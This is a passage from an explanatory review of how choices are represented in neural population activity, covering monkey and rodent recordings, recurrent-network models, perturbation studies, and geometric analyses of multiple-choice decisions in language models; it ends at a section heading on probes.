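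The recordings came from in and around the frontal eye field, a part of prefrontal cortex involved in selecting and making saccades. They covered 388 single neurons and 1,014 multi-unit signals, which combine spikes from neurons that could not be separated in the recording. Most of these units were recorded in separate sessions, so the "population state" combines averages from different days.

To find the axes, the researchers first ran a principal component analysis on the averaged responses and kept 12 components, which reduces noise. (The arousal that swamped the choice in the two-neuron example would have done less harm here, because averaging over trials removes much of it.) They then fitted a regression to each unit's firing rate:

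rate = β₁ · choice + β₂ · motion + β₃ · colour + β₄ · context + constant

The β₁ values give the choice direction, and the other weights give the directions for motion, colour and context. A last step removes the overlap between the four vectors, so the right angles between the published axes come from the method. The data determine how much the activity varies along each axis after this step. In one of the animals, monkey F, the weights for colour and choice were strongly correlated, and the remaining colour axis explained little of the variance.

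While the dots were on the screen, the state moved gradually along the choice axis, in opposite directions for the two targets, and it stayed there after the dots disappeared. It also moved out along the motion and colour axes, further for stronger evidence, and returned by the time the dots went off. Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, estimated the axes separately under the two cues and found that they largely overlapped. One direction could therefore be used to decode the choice under both cues, as the reading across contexts would predict, at least for decodability.

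In monkey A, strong motion moved the state further along the motion axis when the monkey was judging colour than medium motion did when it was judging motion. Yet the strong motion had almost no effect on the choice, while the medium motion had a large one. A decoder could therefore read motion from prefrontal cortex on trials where the monkey made hardly any use of it. This was surprising because a common view held that attention filters out irrelevant input in earlier sensory areas, before it reaches prefrontal cortex. The motion results were similar in monkey F, but its colour results were too ambiguous to confirm or exclude early filtering.

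It is harder to say how the brain keeps the irrelevant evidence from affecting the choice. Mante and colleagues proposed that the prefrontal circuit selects the relevant evidence through its recurrent dynamics. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) later fitted dynamical models to prefrontal recordings. They found that models in which context changes the recurrent dynamics performed as well as models in which context subtly changes the inputs. Strong irrelevant signals in prefrontal cortex are therefore evidence against complete filtering, but a small adjustment upstream could still keep those signals from affecting the choice.

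### Keeping two offers apart

To choose between an offer on the left and one on the right, an animal's brain must keep track of which value belongs to which side. Johnston, Fine and colleagues (2023), in *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization*, studied this *binding* problem in six macaques that gambled for juice. Two offers appeared one after the other on opposite sides of a screen, each with its own probability and size of reward, and the monkey then looked at the one it wanted. The data covered 929 neurons in five reward-sensitive regions: orbitofrontal cortex, ventromedial prefrontal cortex, pregenual cingulate cortex, posterior cingulate cortex and the ventral striatum.

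For each region, regression gave one vector for the value of left offers, v_L, and another for the value of right offers, v_R. Suppose both have length one and the state is a v_L + b v_R when the left offer is worth a and the right one b. If the two vectors are identical, an offer of 3 on the left and 1 on the right produces the same state, 4v_L, as 1 on the left and 3 on the right, so no decoder could tell these cases apart.

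Perpendicular vectors solve the problem, since the two states are then 2.83 apart, but a decoder trained to read value from left offers can't read it from right offers. With an intermediate arrangement, such as v_L = (1, 0) and v_R = (0.6, 0.8), the two states are (3.6, 0.8) and (2.8, 2.4), which are 1.79 apart, and a decoder trained on left offers responds to right offers 60% as strongly as to left ones.

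The brain data mostly showed this intermediate arrangement. In all five regions, the two value vectors were significantly less aligned than parallel vectors with the same noise would have been, but they were still significantly correlated in every region except the posterior cingulate. Johnston and colleagues also trained decoders on left offers and tested them on right ones, and the decoders performed about as well as predicted from the geometry. The geometry in the posterior cingulate favoured reliable binding, while that in the ventral striatum favoured generalisation. In a more detailed analysis of the ventral striatum, the researchers found no reliable sign of the separation that binding requires.

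These results show what a decoder could do. A later brain area may recover "3 on the left" from the overlapping vectors in the same way, but the recordings do not include that area's readout. The subspaces also represent values, which are inputs to the choice, so they would not count as choice subspaces even if the animal used them.

### What happens to an option once the monkey can decide

Johnston and colleagues found that the direction representing an offer's value also depends on whether the offer is on the screen or in memory. The first and second offers had similar representations when each appeared. But once the second offer was showing, the remembered value of the first lay along a direction perpendicular to the one for visible offers, so an axis fitted to visible offers would have missed it. This held in every region, though it means little in the ventral striatum, where the remembered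 value could not be decoded reliably.

*The Transition from Evaluation to Selection Involves Neural Subspace Reorganization*, an earlier study of orbitofrontal and ventromedial prefrontal cortex by Yoo and Hayden, described a similar shift between the period when a monkey sees only one offer and the period when it can compare two. Neurons active in both periods seemed to come from a single pool. Yoo and Hayden suggest that the shift keeps value signals from triggering a choice too early.

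More recently, Li, Chrysanthidis and Brincat (2026) recorded from monkeys' lateral prefrontal cortex and followed how it represented two options through a decision. The monkeys saw a target and a cue to its value, then a second target and its cue, and had to look towards the more valuable target. Until the values allowed a decision, the activity distinguished the targets by the order in which they appeared. According to the Picower Institute, the MIT centre where the team works, activity representing the locations of first targets lay in one plane of the state space and activity representing those of second targets lay in another, with the two planes closer to perpendicular than parallel.

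Once a decision was possible, the location of the chosen target was now represented in one plane, whether it had come first or second, and the location of the unchosen target in an orthogonal plane. The representation of the chosen target also expanded. Li and colleagues suggest that this makes the choice easy to pass on, since a later area could use one decoder to read out the chosen location regardless of the order.

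Whether the subspace for a choice has moved, which would count against the reading across time, depends on how one describes the role. If the role is to hold the location of the first target, one subspace plays it before the decision and another plays it after. If the role is to hold the location of the chosen target, no subspace plays it until there is a choice, and afterwards the same subspace plays it regardless of the order of the targets. The rotation is therefore a problem for fitting an axis to an option early in the trial and expecting it to work at the end, but much less of a problem for the claim that the choice, once made, has its own subspace.

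### The same decision subspace for new problems

Tian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-specific schema reuse supports flexible learning to learn in the primate brain*, tested whether a decision subspace persists when an animal learns something new. Three macaques learned to match each of two unfamiliar images to an upper or a lower button (problem A). They then learned one or two more problems with new images before returning to A. The researchers recorded from dorsal premotor cortex, which helps plan actions, and analysed only the last second before the buttons appeared.

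Decoders trained on the first run of problems could identify both the image and the button. In one monkey, they got the button right on 92% to 100% of test trials and the image on 48% to 72%, where chance was 17%. When problem A returned with the same images, the button decoder still worked, but the image decoder fell to about chance. A button decoder trained on problem A alone also worked on the new problems. Tian and colleagues conclude that the monkeys reused a decision subspace while the code for stimuli could change.

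The evidence for the decision half of this is better, because slow drift in the neurons' firing cannot explain why the button decoder kept working. Each problem had one image per button, and the problems came in a fixed order. A decoder could therefore tell two "upper button" images apart using anything that differed between early and late parts of the session, including drift. Such a decoder would fail when problem A came back later, even if the code for the images had not changed.

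The researchers also measured the angle between the decision and stimulus subspaces. It was closer to 90 degrees with the real labels than with shuffled ones, and averaged 81 degrees in one session they chose as an illustration. They argue that this near-orthogonality lets the animal learn new images without disturbing what it knows about deciding. That is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the angle, so it cannot show that the angle protects the old knowledge.

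### Stimulus, choice and movement

In a typical task, a monkey sees rightward motion, judges it to be rightward and then looks right. The stimulus, the choice and the movement are different variables, but they always agree on correct trials. Suppose a neuron fires 10 spikes per second more for rightward motion and has nothing to do with the choice. If the two stimuli are equally common and the monkey is right 90% of the time on each, the neuron will fire 8 spikes per second more before right choices than before left ones. Subtracting the average states for the two choices would therefore give it a large weight on the "choice" axis. A regression that includes the stimulus can correct for this, but it relies on the error trials, which are few.

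One of the links between geometry and behaviour in Johnston and colleagues' study relies on a decoder trained to distinguish whether the left or the right offer was more valuable, using only trials on which the monkey chose the more valuable one. When the monkey chose the less valuable offer, the decoder's output shifted away from the correct answer in orbitofrontal and posterior cingulate cortex. Johnston and colleagues interpret this shift as the brain attaching values to the wrong sides. But in the training trials, the monkey always looked toward the better offer, so the decoder may have picked up the planned eye movement, which is toward the worse offer when the monkey chooses badly.

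A control in the study doesn't exclude this explanation. A decoder for whether the first or second offer was better showed no such shift, but the order of the sides was random, so that decoder could not have used a plan to look left. The sample was also small, with six sessions from the orbitofrontal cortex and two from the posterior cingulate.

Separating decisions from movements requires a task in which the two don't always vary together. Tian and colleagues swapped the buttons assigned to the images of problem A for two of their monkeys. This reversed the rule but kept the movements the same, and activity in the decision subspace then resembled the original activity much less. They infer that the subspace represents decisions rather than movements.

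The result is puzzling, however, because the decision to press the upper button was also the same as before. If the reversal rules out a simple code for the movement, it also rules out a simple code for which button the monkey chose. The subspace may encode something more specific, such as a choice under a particular rule. Or the monkeys may have been less certain, since they took much longer to learn the reversal and did not always master it. Across problems, the monkeys learned faster when the activity resembled that in problem A. But the reversed problem was both the slowest to learn and the least similar to problem A, so it may account for much of that relationship.

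*Abstract deliberation by visuomotor neurons in prefrontal cortex* (2024) reports a clearer separation between category and movement. The activity of many prefrontal units predicted both the monkey's judgment of the stimulus category and its upcoming motor response. The category activity formed first and varied with the strength of the evidence and the monkey's expectations. The motor plan emerged later, along an orthogonal dimension. If the task had always paired each category with one movement, an analyst could have called either dimension the choice subspace.

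### One variable, many dimensions

When researchers estimate the choice axis separately at each moment of a trial, it also tends to rotate. For example, Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, found that prefrontal activity first accumulated along a line and then showed rotational dynamics. This could mean that the brain moves its representation of the choice from one subspace to another.

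Genkin, Shenoy and colleagues (2025), in *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex*, offer a simpler explanation. Two monkeys judged whether a checkerboard was mostly red or mostly green and touched the target of that colour, which could be on either side. The researchers modelled the premotor activity with a single hidden number x(t), which drifts towards one boundary for a left choice and another for a right one:

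dx/dt = −D dΦ/dx + √(2D) ξ(t)

Here Φ is a landscape whose slope pushes x, ξ is random noise, and D sets how strongly x responds to both. Each neuron has its own *tuning function*, fᵢ(x), which gives its firing rate at each value of x and may have any shape. The model estimated the landscape and all the tuning functions from the spikes, without using the monkey's choices.

A version in which all the neurons in a session shared one x explained the spikes about as well as separate models for each neuron, or better. The shared x also made it possible to predict a neuron's activity from the other neurons. In one monkey, this worked better than using the neuron's own average rate, and in the other the advantage fell just short of significance. In a typical session, x predicted 90% of one monkey's choices and 73% of the other's, after adjusting for unequal numbers of each choice. A standard decoder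 trained directly on the choices did worse.

Two hypothetical neurons show how this can produce a rotating axis. They fire at 20 + 10x and 20 + 10x³ spikes per second, where x runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). Early in a trial, when x is about 0.2 before right choices and −0.2 before left ones, the difference between the average firing rates for the two choices is (4, 0.16), which lies almost along the first neuron's axis. At the end, when x is +1 or −1, the difference is (20, 20), at 45 degrees to that axis. The choice axis has turned by about 43 degrees, although each neuron's firing rate depends on x in the same way throughout. The pairs of firing rates lie on a fixed curve, and each straight axis approximates a different part of it.

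Genkin and colleagues suggest that rotating choice axes in general may be approximations of this kind. Their evidence is from premotor cortex, so how far the explanation extends to prefrontal cortex is still unknown. If it does extend there, the choice may have a stable implementation that is not a single direction. The premotor curve bends through many dimensions, and the largest three account for 88% of its variance. Decoding accuracy would not have revealed the curvature, because when the researchers replaced the tuning functions and landscapes with linear approximations, the model predicted the choices just as accurately, although it explained the spikes less well.

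The number of dimensions can also change with the way an animal reports its choice. In *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations* (Zylberberg and Shadlen, 2026), two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots. They looked at a neutral target to report that they had decided, and later at one of two other targets to report what they had decided. In the usual task, one eye movement does both, and recordings from the lateral intraparietal area, a part of parietal cortex, have shown a single decision variable. With two reports, the "when" and the "what" of the decision lay along orthogonal directions in that area's activity and were carried by largely different neurons.

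Two random directions in a space of 130 dimensions, about the number of neurons per session in one of the monkeys, usually lie within ten degrees of perpendicular, so an angle near 90 degrees is expected by chance. So and colleagues shuffled the decoder weights among neurons and obtained angles that did not differ from the measured ones. The measured directions were therefore about as unrelated as chance would make them, with no sign of a special arrangement to keep them separate.

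A model in which a single stream of evidence accumulates to a limit nevertheless accounted for both the timing of the first eye movement and the accuracy of the second, which suggests one underlying process. The extra dimension therefore does not imply a second decision, and So and colleagues treat the number of dimensions and the structure of the computation as separate questions. They also found that, from 200 to 300 milliseconds after the dots began to move, fluctuations in the "what" activity increasingly predicted later fluctuations in the "when" activity. They take this as a sign that the "what" neurons pass information to the "when" neurons. But an unrecorded area that drove both, with a longer delay to the "when" neurons, could produce the same sequence. To tell these apart, an experimenter would have to change the "what" activity and see whether the "when" activity changes too.

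## Perturbed brains and trained recurrent networks

Predicting how a change in neural activity would affect a choice requires a model of how each neural state leads to the next. Neuroscientists usually use *recurrent networks*, whose units feed back onto one another, so the state keeps changing after an input ends. Researchers can build such a network by hand, train it on the animal's task or fit it to recordings, and then alter any unit or connection in it.

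### Adding up evidence along a line

Suppose a rat hears a series of clicks and has to decide whether more of them came from the left or the right. Between clicks, its running total should stay constant. A network can achieve this with a *line attractor*, a line of stable states to which nearby activity returns. The position along the line represents the total, so the line is the network's choice axis.

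Each click knocks the state off the line, and the connections between the units determine where it comes back. Near the line, the state changes between clicks approximately as

dr/dt = Mr

where M is a matrix and r is the displacement from the starting point on the line. Let ρ be a vector of length one along the line. States on the line stay where they are, so Mρ = 0. There is also a vector s for which sᵀM = 0, scaled so that s · ρ = 1. The number s · r stays constant between clicks, because its rate of change is sᵀMr = 0. A click that displaces the state by i sets this number to s · i. Once the state is back on the line, r = aρ for some number a, and s · r = a. So the click has moved the total by exactly s · i. Researchers call s the *selection vector*, because it determines how much of each input ends up in the total.

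In a two-neuron example, activity relative to baseline follows dr₁/dt = −r₂ and dr₂/dt = −r₂. As neuron 2's activity decays to zero, neuron 1's activity falls by the same amount. If a click moves the state from (0, 0) to (1, 0.8), the state therefore settles at (0.2, 0). The choice axis, ρ = (1, 0), lies along neuron 1, and the selection vector, s = (1, −1), is at 45 degrees to it.

If neuron 1 fades instead, with dr₁/dt = −r₁ and dr₂/dt = −r₁, the same click ends at (0, −0.2). The selection vector is still (1, −1), so every click changes the total by the same amount as before, but the choice axis is now (0, −1), perpendicular to the old one. *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* (Pagan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) notes that s · ρ = 1 is the only constraint between the two vectors. Knowing exactly how a network weighs evidence is therefore not enough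 to identify the axis that holds the result.

Within one network and one context, ρ and s are both unique, but they have to be found with different experiments. The state varies along ρ from trial to trial, so recordings can reveal ρ. Finding s requires observing what happens after the state is displaced.

### Three ways to disregard a click

Pagan and colleagues trained rats on a task with two rules. On each trial, a rat heard 1.3 seconds of clicks, each from a left or right speaker and each high or low in pitch. Under the location rule, it had to turn towards the side with more clicks. Under the pitch rule, it had to turn right if there were more high clicks and left if there were more low ones. The same sounds could therefore require opposite turns, just as the same dots could require opposite choices in the monkey task of Mante and colleagues.

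To solve this task, a network needs a click's location to move the total further when location is relevant. The difference between the two contexts splits into two parts:

s_rel · i_rel − s_irr · i_irr = s̄ · Δi + Δs · ī

Here a bar means the average over the two contexts and Δ means the difference between them. The first part comes from a change in the input, and the second from a change in the selection vector, and therefore in the recurrent dynamics. Pagan and colleagues divide the input change into components along and perpendicular to the choice axis. If the choice axis is the same in both contexts, every network that solves the task uses some mixture of these three mechanisms.

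Two neurons are enough to show all three. In each row of the table, the choice axis is neuron 1, a relevant click moves the total by 1, and an irrelevant click doesn't move it.

| What the context changes | Relevant click | Irrelevant click | Difference along the choice axis at first | Difference after settling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection vector | i = (1, 1), s = (1, 0) | i = (1, 1), s = (1, −1) | 0 | 1 |
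| Input, perpendicular to the choice axis | i = (1, 0), s = (1, −1) | i = (1, 1), s = (1, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| Input, along the choice axis | i = (2, 1), s = (1, −1) | i = (1, 1), s = (1, −1) | 1 | 1 |

The irrelevant click still produces a response in every row, and in the second row this response is larger than the one to the relevant click. Strong irrelevant signals like those in the monkey recordings are therefore compatible with a change in the input.

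The mechanisms do differ in timing. When the context changes the input along the choice axis, relevant and irrelevant clicks affect that axis differently right away. With the other two mechanisms, the effects start out the same and separate only as the network settles. Under these mechanisms, if the rat commits to a choice just after a click, the network has no time to discount the click, so late clicks should influence the choice almost equally under both rules.

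### Rats that solve the same task differently

Pagan and colleagues tested this prediction in seven rats, recording 3,495 neurons from two frontal regions, mainly the frontal orienting fields. They used the recordings to estimate how quickly the effects of relevant and irrelevant clicks separated along the choice axis. They used the rats' behaviour to estimate how much more a click influenced the choice when it was relevant, and how this difference varied with the click's timing in the trial. To keep the two measures independent, they used clicks from the first half of the stimulus for the neural measure and clicks from the second half for the behavioural one.

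All the rats performed well, but they differed widely on both measures, and how a rat handled location did not predict how it handled pitch. The two measures were negatively correlated, as the theory predicts, with a correlation of −0.73 over the 14 combinations of rat and feature. For each feature alone the correlation was −0.71, which with only seven rats falls short of the usual threshold for significance. The result suggests that the rats really do differ in mechanism, since noise in either measure would have weakened the correlation.

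The choice axis hardly changed with the rule. The angle between the axes for the two rules averaged 1.6 degrees, and in six of the seven rats it did not differ significantly from zero. The way evidence reached this shared axis, however, varied between rats and even between features in one rat. A role such as "accumulates the relevant evidence" does not specify how the evidence reaches the axis. Pagan and colleagues also cite a study of monkey parietal cortex in which the choice axis did rotate between contexts, so the axis is not always stable.

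Timing along the choice axis cannot distinguish the first two rows of the table, because the difference grows the same way in both. Pagan and colleagues therefore could not tell whether a slow rat changed its recurrent dynamics or its inputs. To tell, they would have had to estimate the selection vector under each rule.

Their simulations also cast doubt on an older argument from trained networks to the brain. Mante and colleagues had trained recurrent networks on the monkeys' task and found that context changed the selection vector, which made this the leading hypothesis for the brain. But their mathematical approximation could not have revealed a change in the input. Pagan and colleagues trained 1,000 networks and analysed them with an approximation that can reveal such a change, and most still relied chiefly on the selection vector. They then constructed networks with any mixture of mechanisms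 they chose, and all of these produced averaged trajectories similar to the recordings. The trained networks therefore agree because of how they were trained, not because the task requires it, much as small weights can fix the geometry of a linear network.

A network's architecture can also restrict it to the opposite mechanism. In *Elucidating the Selection Mechanisms in Context-Dependent Computation through Low-Rank Neural Network Modeling*, Zhang, Feng and Min (2025) trained networks whose recurrent connections had rank one, so all feedback passed through a single pattern of activity. These networks solved the task, but their selection vectors stayed the same in both contexts, so only the input could change. Even so, the standard analysis of their averaged activity showed a clear representation of the irrelevant evidence.

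Fitting a model directly to recordings also leaves the ambiguity unresolved. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues fitted linear models to the monkey data, and a model whose recurrent dynamics changed between contexts did about as well as one whose inputs changed. A model that kept both the same across contexts did much worse, so the recordings do count against that possibility. In the model with changing inputs, the motion signal was on average 38% weaker when it was irrelevant than when it was relevant, and the colour signal was 22% weaker. Recordings from the areas that send input to prefrontal cortex could be used to test for reductions of that size.

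### Fitting a small circuit to a large network

Langdon and Engel, in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, look for directions that could produce the behaviour as well as correlate with it. Their *latent circuit* is a small recurrent network with one node for each task variable. A matrix Q relates its state x to the state y of the large network:

y = Qx

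dx/dt = −x + f(w_rec x + w_in u)

z = w_out x

The columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors in the large network's state space, one for each node. The inputs are u, the outputs are z, and f replaces negative values with zero. The fitting procedure chooses Q and all the weights to minimise the sum of ‖y − Qx‖² + ‖z − w_out x‖² over trials and times. These vectors therefore have to account for the activity, while the interactions between the nodes have to generate that activity and the correct choices.

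Langdon and Engel first applied this to a network of 50 units trained on the colour-and-motion task. Their small circuit had eight nodes, two each for context, colour, motion and choice, and explained 96% of the variance in activity on test data. The colour-context node inhibited the motion nodes, and the motion-context node inhibited the colour nodes. This weakened irrelevant evidence before it could affect the choice. Pagan and colleagues classify an idealised version of this circuit as a pure change in input perpendicular to the choice axis, the second row of the table above.

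The fit uses only activity and outputs, so the large network's connections provide an independent check. If the fit is exact, QᵀW_recQ, the large network's recurrent weights projected using Q, equals the small circuit's weights w_rec. By the same relationship, changing the small circuit's connection from node j to node i by δ corresponds to adding δqᵢqⱼᵀ to the large network's weights, where qᵢ and qⱼ are columns of Q. For example, weakening the inhibition from the colour-context node to the motion nodes should let motion influence choices that ought to depend on colour. Langdon and Engel made changes of this form to the large network's weights, and its behaviour changed as predicted from the small circuit.

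Earlier correlation-based analyses had found little suppression of irrelevant evidence, both in trained networks and in monkey prefrontal cortex. By perturbing their network, Langdon and Engel found that such methods tend to pick out representations that do not affect behaviour. The four-unit network suggests why. Its smallest perfect probe put half its weight on unit 2, which copied the choice but did not influence the output. Similarly, a regression for motion gives weight to any activity that varies with motion, including activity that does not influence the choice. If that activity stays strong when motion is irrelevant, the motion signal as a whole appears not to be suppressed.

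Langdon and Engel fitted the latent circuit to the monkey recordings and found a similar pattern of suppression. This is weaker evidence than the result in the trained network, because nobody altered the monkeys' connections to test it. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues had fitted the same recordings equally well with two different mechanisms, and Langdon and Engel warn that a good fit does not guarantee that the mechanism is correct.

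### Decisions tipped from outside the choice axis

In a line attractor, a push along the choice axis is permanent. Since s · ρ = 1, moving the state one unit along the axis leaves it one unit further on. Other networks behave differently. Consider one in which r₁ carries the choice and

dr₁/dt = −r₁ + 10r₂, dr₂/dt = −r₂

A push of size 1 along r₁ fades. A push of the same size along r₂ also fades, but first it drives r₁ up to about 3.7. This *transient amplification* arises because r₂ affects r₁ but r₁ does not affect r₂. If the network also had two stable states with a boundary two units away, only the push along r₂ would carry the state across.

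Pereira-Obilinovic, Daie and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in a network fitted to mouse recordings (*Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification*). The mice heard a high or low tone, waited 1.2 seconds, then licked left or right. The recordings covered 7,884 neurons in the anterior lateral motor cortex, an area that holds the planned lick during the delay. The network had one unit for each neuron in the hemisphere it modelled.

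The researchers defined three *coding dimensions*, the directions that best separated the two kinds of trial during the tone, late in the delay and during the response. They call the late-delay dimension the choice dimension. Their main model added seven *residual dimensions*, perpendicular to the first three, which training could use in any way that helped reproduce the activity. With three dimensions, the model already explained near 90% of the variance. The residual dimensions mattered more for keeping the model's coding dimensions aligned with those in the data.

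Brief pushes along the choice dimension early in the delay mostly faded, and the network still reached its original choice. Pushes of the same strength along some residual dimensions reversed the choice, although each of these dimensions accounted for only 1% to 4% of the variance in activity. Late in the delay, the network also became more sensitive to pushes along the choice dimension. Random pushes perpendicular to all ten dimensions had no effect.

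Perturbing individual units of the model gave the same result. Perturbing the 20 to 30 units that contributed most to an influential residual dimension could reverse the choice, even though their activity differed between left and right trials by an average of only 0.3 spikes per second. The units most aligned with the choice dimension differed by an average of 15 spikes per second, but perturbing them had only a brief effect. An experimenter who selected neurons by their choice signal would therefore have missed the units that could reverse the choice.

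Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues made all these perturbations in the model. They cite an earlier experiment that aimed light at selected neurons in the same area in mice as showing the same pattern. The individual residual dimensions also call for some caution, because rotating the seven directions among themselves and adjusting their interactions to match leaves the network's activity exactly the same. The fit identifies only the space they span, and a different choice of directions within it would spread the influence differently.

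Another concern is that activity varies so little along these directions that a push as strong as one along the choice dimension may take the state well outside its usual range. In the four-unit network, a push along unit 3 did this and reversed the output, although that unit never varied in ordinary runs. An analysis of single trials partly addresses this concern. For a session with 102 neurons recorded together, the researchers gave the model a small constant input on each trial, fitted to that trial's activity. A classifier using only these inputs could separate correct from incorrect trials with 91% accuracy for one side and 93% for the other.

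This accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because the constant inputs are the model's main way to produce a wrong choice after the right tone. The inputs' direction is more informative. Inputs confined to the coding dimensions did not reliably cause errors, but inputs of equal strength with a large enough residual part did. Ordinary mistakes in the model therefore seem to begin largely outside the coding dimensions. The decision can still end up along the choice dimension, since the researchers judged each reversal by the network's final position along it.

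### Silencing parietal cortex

Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, where earlier recordings had found a single decision variable, gave neuroscientists one of their best examples of activity that seems to follow a decision as it forms. *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (Katz et al., 2016) confirmed that firing there resembled the accumulation of evidence and correlated strongly with monkeys' choices about moving dots. But when a drug temporarily inactivated the area, the monkeys judged the motion as well as before. The drug did have an effect in a separate task with a free choice of targets, where it influenced where the monkeys looked. Motion judgments also stayed unaffected over trials and sessions, which Katz and colleagues took as evidence against several kinds of compensation by other areas.

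Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, suspected that the earlier experiments had silenced too few of the relevant neurons. They mapped these neurons first, inactivated about 1.5 times as much tissue, and examined the first hundred trials separately. Two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and two judged which of two targets had appeared first. At first, all four chose the side opposite the inactivated hemisphere less often. In sessions with a clear initial bias, they got only about 60% of trials right when that side was correct, compared with 80% to 100% when the other side was correct.

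The bias then faded and was almost gone by trial 500, although recordings confirmed that the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys that received the drug muscimol, the bias also weakened from one session to the next. When two monkeys were offered treats on both sides at the end of the experiment, they still strongly preferred the treat on the unaffected side, so their improvement was specific to the trained decisions. Jeurissen and colleagues conclude that other neurons had taken over, though they do not know which. The candidates include the same area in the other hemisphere, frontal areas with similar activity, and nearby neurons that the drug did not reach.

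The two studies' results conflict less than their titles suggest. Jeurissen and colleagues found a bias towards one side, without a consistent loss of sensitivity to the evidence. A monkey that partly neglects one side of space would show such a bias even if another brain area accumulated the evidence, and the free-choice result of Katz and colleagues was also a preference for one side. Jeurissen and colleagues reply that the intact hemisphere represents the evidence for both options, so silencing one side should mainly produce a bias. Their results establish that the area normally contributes to these choices, but not that it accumulates the evidence.

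Neither result would identify a choice subspace. Silencing an area removes activity along every direction at once. In the four-unit network, setting all the units to zero would abolish the choice, although only unit 1 carries it to the output. Pagan and colleagues found that rats needed their frontal orienting fields to perform the task accurately, which is compatible with all three mechanisms in the table. If silencing an area has no effect, the area may still have a choice subspace that the animal doesn't need because a second area carries a copy of the choice.

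Silencing neurons can reveal more when the experimenter also measures the signals that remain. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* (2026) measures how well electrical signals from tissue in two visual areas of monkeys predict choices, before and after inactivating the local neurons. A choice signal that remains after inactivation must have a source other than the firing of those neurons, such as feedback from areas where the decision has already formed.

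### Stimulating along chosen directions

The natural way to test a choice direction is to push activity along it and then along other directions. In the first two-neuron network above, a push of length one along the choice axis (1, 0) moves the total by 1. The same push moves the total by 1.41 along (1, −1)/√2, the direction of the selection vector, and has no lasting effect along (1, 1)/√2. In a larger network, enough pushes in different directions would recover the whole selection vector, but recordings of ordinary trials are not guaranteed to.

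Such pushes could also distinguish the two kinds of network in this section. A push along the choice axis should last in a line attractor, but in the model of Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues it should fade early in the delay. Each account may be right about a different brain, since one is based on rats accumulating evidence and the other on mice remembering a single instruction.

Experimenters currently stimulate neurons rather than abstract directions. *Two-photon stimulation* uses focused light to activate selected cells that researchers have already made light-sensitive. In *A latent pool of neurons silenced by sensory-evoked inhibition can be recruited* (2024), experimenters used this method to stimulate groups of neurons that favoured one side or the other while 13 mice discriminated between touches to their whiskers. For *Single-Cell Perturbations Reveal Selective Modulation of Causal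 Connectivity During Decision-Making* (2026), researchers identified the neurons with the strongest choice preferences on one day and stimulated them on a later day. They also stimulated randomly chosen neurons for comparison. This comparison is valuable because neurons with weak preferences may have a large influence, as they did in the mouse model.

Exciting the neurons that prefer one option can also move activity along axes other than the choice axis. In the two-neuron example at the start, neuron 1 fired more before right choices, neuron 2 fired more before left ones, and both fired more when arousal was higher. Exciting neuron 1 alone moves the state by (1, 0), which is the sum of (½, −½) along the choice axis and (½, ½) along the arousal axis. If the animal then chooses right more often, either part could be responsible. Pushing along the choice axis alone requires raising one neuron's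 firing and lowering the other's by the same amount, and a control push along the arousal axis requires raising both by the same amount.

Strong stimulation may also act through a dormant direction, one that could affect the choice but rarely does. Experimenters can reduce this risk by keeping the stimulated activity within its ordinary range and by checking whether fluctuations along the same direction predict choices on trials without stimulation.

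## Linear probes on language models

An experimenter can change a language model's internal state along exactly one chosen direction, which brain stimulation only approximates. But much of the evidence about decisions in these models comes only from observing their states, either by studying the shape the states form or by training probes on them.

### Intrinsic dimension during multiple-choice questions

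Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, gave multiple-choice questions to 28 language models and estimated the *intrinsic dimension* of the states at the last token, where the model produces an answer such as "A" or "B". The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the smallest number of coordinates needed to locate any point in it. A circle in a thousand-dimensional space has an intrinsic dimension of one, since a single angle locates any point on it.

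One of the paper's three estimators uses each state's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the number of points within a distance r grows roughly as rᵈ, so when d is large the second neighbour is usually hardly further away than the first. If μ is the ratio of the larger distance to the smaller, then

P(μ > m) = m⁻ᵈ

The median ratio is therefore 2 on a line, 1.41 on a surface and 1.07 in ten dimensions, so the ratios observed across many questions give an estimate of the dimension d.

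The estimated dimensions mostly lay between 5 and 37, although the states had 768 to 4,096 entries. The clearest pattern was in the updates from the models' MLPs, the parts of each layer that process one token position at a time. The dimension of these updates rose in the early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell. To find the layer by which a model's answer was settled, Joshi and colleagues also converted the residual stream after each layer directly into token scores, as if that layer were the last. In most models, the answers became accurate around the layer where the dimension peaked, or soon after.

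The paper interprets the fall as compression towards a decision, but describes the evidence as correlational. The pattern also varied between tasks. On simple arithmetic, accuracy in the larger models began to rise when the dimension of the residual stream reached a low point, not a peak. The dimension at the last layer correlated only weakly with accuracy, and the correlation disappeared among models that beat the baseline.

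Even a reliable fall in dimension would not identify a choice subspace. The estimators depend only on distances between states, so rotating all the states into a different subspace would not change the estimate. A low intrinsic dimension also does not imply a small subspace. In the monkey recordings of Genkin and colleagues, one hidden variable described the decision, but the curve it traced bent through many dimensions. The remaining variation may not all concern the choice, either. Three directions are enough to separate four answers, so even with an estimate of 5, some of the variation could reflect other variables, such as the topic of the question.

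In *From Representation to Choice*, Bhatt, Joshi and colleagues (2026) asked multilingual models the same multiple-choice questions in different languages. The models' activation spaces were highly similar across languages, with subtle differences emerging as the decision passed through the layers. This is consistent with one choice subspace serving every language, but does not establish it. Two spaces can be very similar overall and still have different choice directions if the choice accounts for little of the variation, as in the two-neuron example with arousal.

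### A probe that reads dates

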